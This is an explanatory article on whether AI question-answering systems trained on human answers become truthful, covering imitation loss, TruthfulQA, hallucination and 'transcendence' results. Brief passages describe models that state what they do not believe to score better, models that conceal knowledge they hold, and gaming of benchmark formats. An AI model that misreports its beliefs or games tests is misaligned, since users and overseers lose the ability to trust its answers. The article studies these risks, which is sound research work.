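# Truthfulness of question-answering systems trained on human answers

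## What it means to train a system on human answers

A question-answering system, such as a chatbot, is a computer program that takes questions and answers them in ordinary language. Developers build these systems from text that people wrote, part of which usually consists of answers to particular questions. A system may learn from these answers to say what is true, or it may learn to say what the people who wrote them would say. The two behaviours differ when those people are mistaken, and the difference matters most when nobody can tell that they are. Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours results from training, and about whether developers can choose between them.

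### How developers build such a system

Developers start with a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. They train it on very large collections of text, most of which people wrote and put on the web. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes this as training a system to imitate what humans would say or write in a given context.

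A model at this stage continues text and has no settled way of responding to a request. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, since questions often come in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. For a question-answering system, these texts are questions paired with answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on current methods, treats this step as standard practice across many language models. The answerers are the people who wrote these answers, and imitation training means training a model to give high probability to what they wrote, with no separate check on whether it is true.

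Many developers add a stage in which people judge the model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations, trained a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then trained the first model further towards higher predicted preference. After one pass through the demonstrations, the fine-tuned model began to overfit and matched demonstrations outside the training set less well, but more passes still raised people's ratings of its answers. Matching what people write is therefore a different target from pleasing the people who read it, and neither target is truth. Evans and colleagues point out that training on demonstrations and training on preferences both depend on humans as the source of ground truth.

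### What the objective rewards

Imitation training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure how far the model is from the training answers. For each question, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person wrote. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and large when it is close to 0. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

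Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write this down for a group of *k* answerers. Let *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that answerer *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. If a randomly chosen member of the group answers each question, the training answers follow the group's average:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The loss of a model *f* is then

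$$L(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x)\Big]$$

This quantity equals a constant that depends only on the answerers, plus a measure of the distance between the model and the answerers' average. The distance is zero when the model matches that average and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, the best possible model is therefore exactly the average of the answerers.

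In a small example, ten neighbours write down when the last bus leaves. Seven write 11:00, the time from an old timetable, and three write 11:40, which is correct. A model that gives probability 0.7 to 11:00 and 0.3 to 11:40 has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible for these answers. A model that gives 0.01 to 11:00 and 0.99 to 11:40 has a loss of about 3.23, more than five times as high. The loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to the answers people wrote, not on whether those answers are correct.

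A system trained to imitate human answers can still be quite accurate, because people write many true things. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 44% across a wide range of standardised tests, well above both chance and the crowdworkers who took them, and that its confidence tracked its accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.81). But the model learns answers that fit the writers' situation, which may differ from the user's. When people in Oxford asked GPT-3 for the closest supermarket, it named the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which might be right in an American town. The same mismatch affects admissions of ignorance. People write "I don't know" when they lack the information, so a model that imitates them learns to write it when people would not know the answer, rather than when the model itself lacks the information.

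### Truthful and honest

Suppose the system's training text included the bus company's spring timetable, which gave 11:20, as well as the neighbours' replies. The company has since moved the bus to 11:40. A truthful answer matches the facts, so it is 11:40. An honest answer reports what the system takes to be most likely given its information, whether or not that is true, so it is 11:20. A system that perfectly imitated a typical neighbour would answer 11:00, which is neither truthful nor honest.

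Evans and colleagues put the definitions into logical form, with a third term for the remaining link:

- Truthful: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: for every statement *S*, if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

An honest system is truthful if its beliefs are true, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. It is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes. A system that never says anything satisfies both definitions, so Evans also wants systems to be knowledgeable and willing to answer.

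Researchers use the word "honesty" more loosely than this. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions that include giving accurate information, expressing uncertainty properly or admitting limits, and itself defines honesty as a combination of self-knowledge and self-expression. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing training on human answers because it distinguishes two failures that look identical from outside. *Representation Engineering* (2023) notes that most tests of truthfulness check only whether an answer is factually correct, although a wrong answer may come from a lack of ability or from dishonesty. If the system says 11:00, it may have no better information, or it may have the spring timetable and still give the neighbours' answer. More information would fix only the first failure.

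Honesty is also harder to check than truthfulness. One can check whether an answer is truthful by looking at the bus stop, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the system believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into a system's beliefs. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as the better basis for public standards. They also noted that a system under pressure to state a falsehood could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe the falsehood.

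### What it means for a model to know something

The distinction between an honest answer and a merely expected one assumes that a model can know something and not say it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you break a mirror, then says this is a superstition when asked whether it is true. We would ordinarily say that a person who replied this way knew the first answer was false when they gave it.

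Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, connects what a system knows with what it uses to do its task, and argues that it should use the same knowledge to answer questions. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines a system that both trades shares and answers questions. If it buys a share because it expects a merger, it should tell its owner about the merger when asked. His *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* describes a model that can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow but gives answers that conceal it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it makes sense to speak of knowledge in such cases, since a model that correctly predicts the picture from a camera after someone has tampered with the camera must in some way have taken the tampering into account.

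*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact in terms of how the model scores correct and plausible wrong answers to a question. For any given scoring method, knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If a model's scores put Paris above nine out of ten other cities, it knows the capital of France to degree 0.9. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, while internal methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Knowledge is hidden when an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

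Gekhman and colleagues tried this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using three freely available models of seven to nine billion parameters. The probe did better in all three, by 40% on average in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on other questions of the same types, using known correct answers, so the result shows that someone who has such answers can extract the information from the model. It does not show that the model uses that information. The gap also does not show that the models were predicting people, since some of it may come from the way they generate text.

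A model that imitates people may accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no". Evans asks whether such a model knows that the answer is yes. It can predict both answers, but nothing in the prediction task marks either as correct.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls those who ascribe mental states to the models inflationists and those who refuse to deflationists. It defends a modest inflationism that ascribes only mental states with light metaphysical requirements. The answer depends largely on what a belief is. On the account that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. A stricter account requires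 an internal structure that represents the proposition. Language models don't fit either account neatly, because a change of context easily changes what they seem to believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the predictive account. It finds that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful way to describe their behaviour, but it tested only single-shot decisions and concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

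People can debate human answers without settling this question. They need only the weaker claim that a model may contain information that guides its behaviour or that a probe can read, and that its answers may leave this information out.

### Where truth and imitation part

For a given group of answerers, questions fall into three kinds, and training bears on each kind differently.

On questions that the answerers get right, the true answer and the expected answer are the same. Training on these questions makes a system more accurate, but it cannot show whether the system has learned to give true answers or expected ones, because both fit the data equally well.

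The answerers also get some questions wrong that a better-informed person could answer correctly, such as when the last bus leaves. If their wrong answers are in the training data, the loss penalises the correct answer, as in the neighbours' case. When a system repeats the common error, researchers call its answer an imitative falsehood.

The hardest questions are those whose answers nobody training the system can check. Evans and colleagues compare this to a hunter-gatherer hearing that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Trainers can leave such questions out, as Christiano's "naive" strategy does by using only questions that people answer reliably. The system's answers to the other questions then depend on how it generalises, and there are no reliable labels to correct them.

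The boundaries depend on who answers the questions and how well the answers are checked. If scientists answer instead of laypeople, many errors disappear. If trainers spend more on checking, some uncheckable questions become checkable, meaning that the trainers can reliably verify the answers. More capable systems will face more uncheckable questions, because people will want to ask them about matters that no person has worked out.

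There are four competing views on whether a system can do better than its answerers on questions they get wrong and on questions nobody can check, and whether training can make it do so. The simplest is that a system trained by imitation can do no better than its answerers, because the loss rewards it for reproducing their mistakes along with their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model of many answerers can beat each of them if they make different errors and the system favours its most probable answers. The third view, which worries Christiano, is that a capable system will give the answer a person would give even where its own information is better. Christiano and colleagues call such a system a human simulator, as opposed to a direct translator, which reports its own picture of the world. The fourth is the hope that honest answering carries over from checkable questions to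 the rest. Christiano attributes this hope to a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers he has talked to.

Some of these views are compatible. A system could pool neighbours' replies to answer questions about bus times more accurately than any one neighbour, and still give the answer a neighbour would expect to a question that nobody can check.

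## The case that imitation holds a system to its answerers' level

There is a short proof that, under strict assumptions, a system that perfectly imitates people's answers can do no better than those people. Real systems depart from these assumptions, and their answers are sometimes better and sometimes worse than those of the people they imitate.

### The averaging argument

With unlimited data, a perfect imitator gives each answer the answerers' average probability. Zhang and colleagues score such a system with a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number for each pair of question and answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward of a system *f* is its accuracy:

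$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

The system's probabilities enter this formula only as weights in a sum, so the formula is linear in them. Putting in the average of the answerers' probabilities gives the average of the answerers' scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so some answerer does at least as well as the imitator. *Transcendence* states this result as Proposition 1, and it holds for any group of answerers and any choice of test questions.

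Suppose three people answer a set of general-knowledge questions and are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A perfect imitator of the three is right 60% of the time, ten points below the best of them. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Adding a fourth answerer who is right only 20% of the time would lower the imitator's accuracy to 50%. These figures are the same whether the answerers get the same questions wrong or different ones. The imitator matches the best answerer only if all of them are equally accurate.

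The proof assumes that the system gives each answer as often as it predicts people would give it. If two of the three people know when a war ended and the third is always wrong, the imitator must give the third person's date a third of the time. The proof does not cover a system that always gives its most probable answer, the extreme case of low-temperature sampling, because that system would never give the third person's date.

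The proof also assumes that every answerer is equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues note that an imitator might beat the best answerer without this assumption, but they leave the case to future work. For example, a nurse and a mechanic might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test divided equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If a coin toss decides who answers each training question, the imitator also scores 60%. If each of them answers only the questions in their own field, the imitator scores 90%.

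People mostly choose what they write about on the web, so the equal-chance assumption is probably false for much of the text that models learn from. This helps the imitator only where people choose subjects they know about. It doesn't help with a useless cold remedy, for example, because people who believe in the remedy are more likely than others to write about it.

### Imitative falsehoods

Where most writers are wrong about something, a model that imitates them more closely will be wrong more often. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the *TruthfulQA* benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to look for this effect. They distinguish it from ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the correct product is 152,643). A model that fits its training text better should make fewer errors of this kind but produce more imitative falsehoods, which are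 false answers that have a high probability in the training text.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this by asking four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered only that you smash a mirror. The next size up explained what a mirror is and added that you can't see anything if you smash it. The second largest answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

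The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they added 380 similar ones without testing them on the model first. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided stating anything false, so "no comment" counted as truthful.

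The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, was truthful on 58% of the questions. With the standard prompt, the same model was truthful on only 20%. Most of the gain came from non-committal answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A single human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

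Larger models were often less truthful than smaller ones. With the standard prompt, Lin and colleagues obtained these results for GPT-3, whose size they give as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts:

| Parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
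| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column makes the trend less clear. Small models scored well on truth partly because their answers contained so little information, and the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed between the three larger sizes. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness could not help because the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to ready-made true and false answers.

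Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the wording might have been confusing. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these control questions in every model family they tried. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. Larger models were also less truthful on the original questions in GPT-Neo/J, a model family similar to GPT-3 that had played no part in choosing them.

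This is good evidence that larger models were repeating common misconceptions. It is weaker evidence for the averaging argument, because nobody measured how often the writers of the training text were right about these questions. The accuracy of a participant who can look things up doesn't show how accurate those writers were.

### What happened to TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues doubted that making models larger would by itself improve the scores much. They expected larger gains from fine-tuning models with a goal other than imitating web text. Other groups soon reported better results with four new systems. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on people's preferences between answers and given WebGPT a web browser. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had been given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily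 to favour high-quality and scientific sources.

Truthfulness rose with size again among the largest Anthropic, Gopher and InstructGPT models. Anthropic's model still became less truthful with size when the researchers left out the trained-in prompt, so in that case the reversal came from what the developers had added. Gopher's result fits the averaging argument quite well, since better sources should raise the average that a model imitates.

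A straight-line extrapolation of InstructGPT's multiple-choice scores gave a model with 10<sup>20</sup> parameters a score of only 48%, against 95% for people. Lin and colleagues expected actual progress to be faster, and it was much faster. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer to each question. The strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, and the highest scores now often went to the most capable models. Even base models, which are trained only to predict text, seemed to improve with size, though they still scored well below models of similar general ability that had further training.

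The improvement in base models counts against the prediction that scale worsens imitative falsehoods. A larger model may be better at recognising that a question comes from a quiz about myths, where the answer given is usually correct. The training text may also contain the test itself (contamination), since the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021. Developers may also have aimed their later training at questions of this kind. A high score today is therefore weak evidence about misconceptions the test doesn't cover.

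The original multiple-choice format is also flawed because it lists one true answer with four or five false ones, some of which paraphrase each other. A model shown the whole list can therefore look for the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree, which applies a few fixed rules to the answers, could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. The wording of individual answers also gives clues. According to *judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

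Evans, Chua and Lin found that nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, and concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the extra options. This is a rough test, because choosing between two answers is easier anyway. Such exploitation is less of a concern for the 2021 results, because people judged the written answers, and in the multiple-choice version the researchers scored each option separately, without showing the model the whole list.

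### When the answerer knows more or less than the model

Imitation training, also called behavior cloning, can produce false answers even when the answerers are right. Leo Gao explains in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that this problem arises when the person who wrote the answers knows more or less than the model does.

Suppose a receptionist tells callers whether the doctor is in, and can see the doctor's diary while doing so. The doctor is in on 60% of days. A model learns from transcripts of the calls, without the diary. Let *h* stand for what the receptionist sees and the model does not. The best prediction of the answer is then

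$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{h} P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing what the diary says and then answering as if one had read it. The model tells 60% of callers that the doctor is in and the rest that she is out, as firmly as the receptionist would. It never offers to check, because the receptionist never needed to. Gao points out that nothing in the answer shows it is a guess.

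This can happen even when the model's probabilities are accurate. The model gives "she is in" a probability of 0.6, and that answer is correct 60% of the time, but the caller hears "she is in" with no sign of uncertainty.

A model can also have information that the people it imitates lack. If a trainee without the diary always answers "I'll have to ask", a model that has the diary and imitates the trainee learns to give the same reply. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. The same system might make both errors in different subjects. Gao's example is a model that imitates people who can use a calculator for a small penalty. The model will use the calculator too rarely if it is worse than they are at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better. He expects the problem to persist in systems with superhuman abilities, since the objective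 still doesn't train them to match their confidence to their own knowledge.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a related conjecture, that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to hallucinate, meaning to make plausible but false statements. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked the model each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, always with the correct answers.

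The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, but they did a lot if training continued. For a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end. Its accuracy on facts it had known very well before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm extended to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew.

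Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points in their main experiment. However, they attribute it mainly to another cause. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names mixed from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Both kinds were new to the model, and it learned both completely, so if it were learning to answer without a basis, both should have done similar harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on facts the model had learned earlier by as much as 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4.

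In their account, a new fact interferes with similar facts the model already stores. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may place Milan there too. They reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities differ from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

These results weaken the 2024 experiment's support for Gao's argument but don't refute the argument. Both experiments counted errors on facts the model used to know, whereas Gao's argument is about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. They found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data.

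A model trained on admissions of ignorance learns to make them. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model could already answer half the questions, and they replaced the answers to the other half with "I don't know". With early stopping, the trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas a model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained with "I don't know" was more reliable when it answered, but it correctly answered only about 36% of all the questions, so it withheld some answers that it could have got right. Creating the "I don't know" labels also required first testing which questions this particular model could answer, which a person writing answers would not normally do.

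### Fabrication from error-free text

A model can fall below its answerers' level even if every statement in its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing two tasks: producing true statements, and telling true statements from false ones. They show that a model that can't do the second well must also do badly at the first. Let *V* be the set of valid statements, *E* the set of plausible errors, and err the share of the model's output that is false. Then

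$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err<sub>class</sub> is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements from an even mix of true ones and random errors. The term *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration, and it is small after ordinary training because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. If someone's birthday never appears in the text, the model can do no better than a coin toss at classifying claims about it, so err<sub>class</sub> is about one half and nearly all the dates the model produces will be wrong.

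Counting the facts that appear only once gives an estimate of the number of such gaps. If one in five birthday statements in a large sample is about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about one in five further statements will be about somebody new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The person who wrote an obituary knew the date, and a model that states dates as readily without that knowledge is in the same position as the receptionist's imitator.

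The result applies to models that fit the text well, so it doesn't make fabrication inevitable in general. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate, but it would imitate human writing very poorly.

### Systems trained by more than imitation

Proposition 1 stops applying once developers train a system towards anything other than its answerers' average. If they also reward it for correct answers to mathematics problems, for example, copying the average is no longer the best strategy, so the proof no longer implies a ceiling. Such a system may still get most of its knowledge from imitation. Gekhman and colleagues take their results to support the view that models acquire facts mainly in the first stage of training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts.

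The mismatch in knowledge remains whenever developers fine-tune on written answers, even if they also use other training. They can reduce it by matching the answers to what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models, did this.

Fabrication can also outlast imitation because evaluations can reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular evaluations and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, and developers who optimise for these tests encourage guessing. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being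 right has an expected score of −1, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

Common misconceptions have proved easier to remove. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the imitation stage reduces them, along with conspiracy theories. In these cases somebody already knows the right answer, and every question in TruthfulQA comes with a source that supports the correct answer. But when the trainers share the answerers' mistake, their corrections and ratings will favour the same false answer, so further training on them does not steer the system away from it.

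## The case that a model of many answerers can beat each of them

When people answer the same question, they often make different mistakes, so a system that pools their answers can be right more often than any one of them. The averaging proof rules this out only for a system that gives each answer as often as people would. Developers can change how often a trained model gives each answer without changing what it has learned. One such change makes a model that imitates people answer almost as if it were taking a vote among them.

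### How low temperature turns an imitator into a vote

To answer a question, a program draws an answer at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, written *τ*, controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable answers. Let *q<sub>y</sub>* be the probability that the model gives to answer *y*. Zhang and colleagues calculate the adjusted probabilities with the softmax formula:

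$$\text{softmax}(q;\tau)_y = \frac{\exp(q_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(q_{y'}/\tau)}$$

Dividing by a small *τ* widens the gaps between the answers, and the exponential turns those gaps into large ratios. As *τ* approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable answer, or is split equally among answers tied for first. In practice, programs usually use the logarithm of the probability instead of *q<sub>y</sub>*, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at a temperature of 1 and gives the same limit at zero.

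With the logarithmic version, if two of three people know when a war ended, a model imitating all three gives the right date 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 80% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.1.

An ideal imitator's most probable answer is the one its answerers give most often, so Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote. The winning answer needs more support than any other, but not necessarily more than half. Because the vote combines how often each person gives each answer, an answer can win without being anyone's most frequent one. Suppose two hikers each guess which of three paths leads to a hut, and the middle one is correct. One hiker says "left" 60% of the time and "middle" 40%, and the other says "right" 60% of the time and "middle" 40%. Their average is 30% left, 40% middle and 30% right, so a model at very low temperature always answers "middle", although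 each hiker is wrong 60% of the time.

Three propositions in *Transcendence* give conditions under which this works. By Proposition 2, a system beats the best answerer at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it beats the best answerer when it always gives its most probable answer.

Proposition 3 applies this to a single answerer who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. If there are ten possible answers and this person picks at random 90% of the time, they give the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9% of the time. The right answer is still the most common, so a model trained on enough of this person's answers gets every question right at low temperature.

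In Proposition 4, each answerer is always right in their own subject and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two subjects. With 100 such specialists and four possible answers, the correct answer gets 25.75% of the probability and each wrong one gets 24.75%. The proof assumes unlimited data, so this lead is enough for a perfect score. With real data, random variation could easily erase a lead of one percentage point unless thousands of people had answered the question.

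Both propositions assume that random guesses are spread evenly across all possible answers. They also treat each answer as a single item, whereas a language model chooses one word at a time and people phrase the same answer in different ways. A correct answer with five common wordings can lose to a less popular wrong answer with only one wording.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where a player's rating gives a single measure of skill. They made three training sets from a collection of about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, limiting the sets to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. They then trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

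The researchers then rated each model by playing it against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, for 100 games each. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed 1,500.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. In some positions the estimate rose by more than five percentage points. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players may play reasonably well until they blunder seriously at a key moment. If different players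 blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

They explain the third model's failure by a lack of diversity in its training games. They think a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes. As evidence, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games from each set. Moves varied most in the set limited to 1,000 and least in the set limited to 1,500. This measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The experiment also does not rule out the simpler explanation that 1,500 may be about as well as a small model can play from written moves alone.

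Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the scores. This test compares each model with itself at a higher temperature, not with the people who wrote its training text. When a question has an answer, the passage contains it, so the test provides little evidence about mistaken beliefs that many people hold.

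### Three routes past the individual answerer

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its members. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes: skill denoising, in which independent errors cancel out; skill selection, in which the model relies on whoever knows the subject; and skill generalisation, in which the model combines facts that no single person knows all of.

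They tested all three with simulated experts writing about an invented world, so the models could not already know the answers. The world had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They built it from the structure of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave everything a fictional name. Each expert held a mixture of true and false beliefs about this world and wrote short paragraphs stating them.

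**Cancelling independent errors.** In this experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. In each of the other facts, the researchers replaced one entity with another of the same type, such as a different country. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common one. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as the averaging argument predicts.

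**Drawing on whoever knows the subject.** Abreu and colleagues drop the averaging proof's assumption that everyone is equally likely to answer each question. For two answerers *a* and *b*, let *g*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that an answer to question *x* in the training data comes from *a*, and let *r<sub>x</sub>*(*f<sub>a</sub>*) be *a*'s expected score on that question. Theorem 2.1 says that an imitator can beat both of them only if

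$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

The first bracket is positive when *a* is better at the question, and the second is positive when *a* answers it more often. The condition therefore holds only if, on average, the better answerer also answers more often. For the nurse and the mechanic, whose accuracy differs by 60 points in either field, the expression equals 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if each answers only in their own field. If a coin toss decides who answers, the second bracket is always zero and the condition fails. If people write most about the subjects they understand least, the expression is negative.

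The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If *a* is better than *b* at everything and also writes more about everything, the expression is positive, but the imitator still does worse than *a* because it sometimes copies *b*. The imitator beats both people only if *b* outscores *a* when questions are weighted by how often *b* answers them, and *a* outscores *b* when they are weighted by how often *a* answers them. The proof adds these two requirements together. The imitator can beat both people without a low temperature, because differences in who writes about what already shift the average towards the better answers.

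To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different areas of expertise. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts overall. A setting *α* controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. If an expert was right about a share *s* of an area, they wrote down a fact from it with probability *αs* + (1 − *α*). An expert who knew nothing about an area never wrote about it at *α* = 1, but wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up at *α* = 0.8. Accuracy rose with *α* and was nearly perfect with enough experts.

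Abreu and colleagues present selection as the method that works when non-experts share misconceptions, which would make a vote fail. Their experiment is not a very hard test of this, because it seems to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, as in the first experiment. A popular misconception would put the same false answer in many experts' paragraphs, and the few people who knew better would have to write much more than everyone else to outweigh it.

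**Combining facts.** Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model trained on both experts' answers might. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts whose halves belonged to the same expert. They then asked it about two-step facts whose halves belonged to different experts.

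The model answered 34% of these questions correctly. Always naming the most common entity of the right type, such as the most common award, would have scored about 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could name the intermediate entity before answering, it scored over 60%. The researchers point out that this turns the task back into selection, since the model then only has to recall two facts that individual experts had written down.

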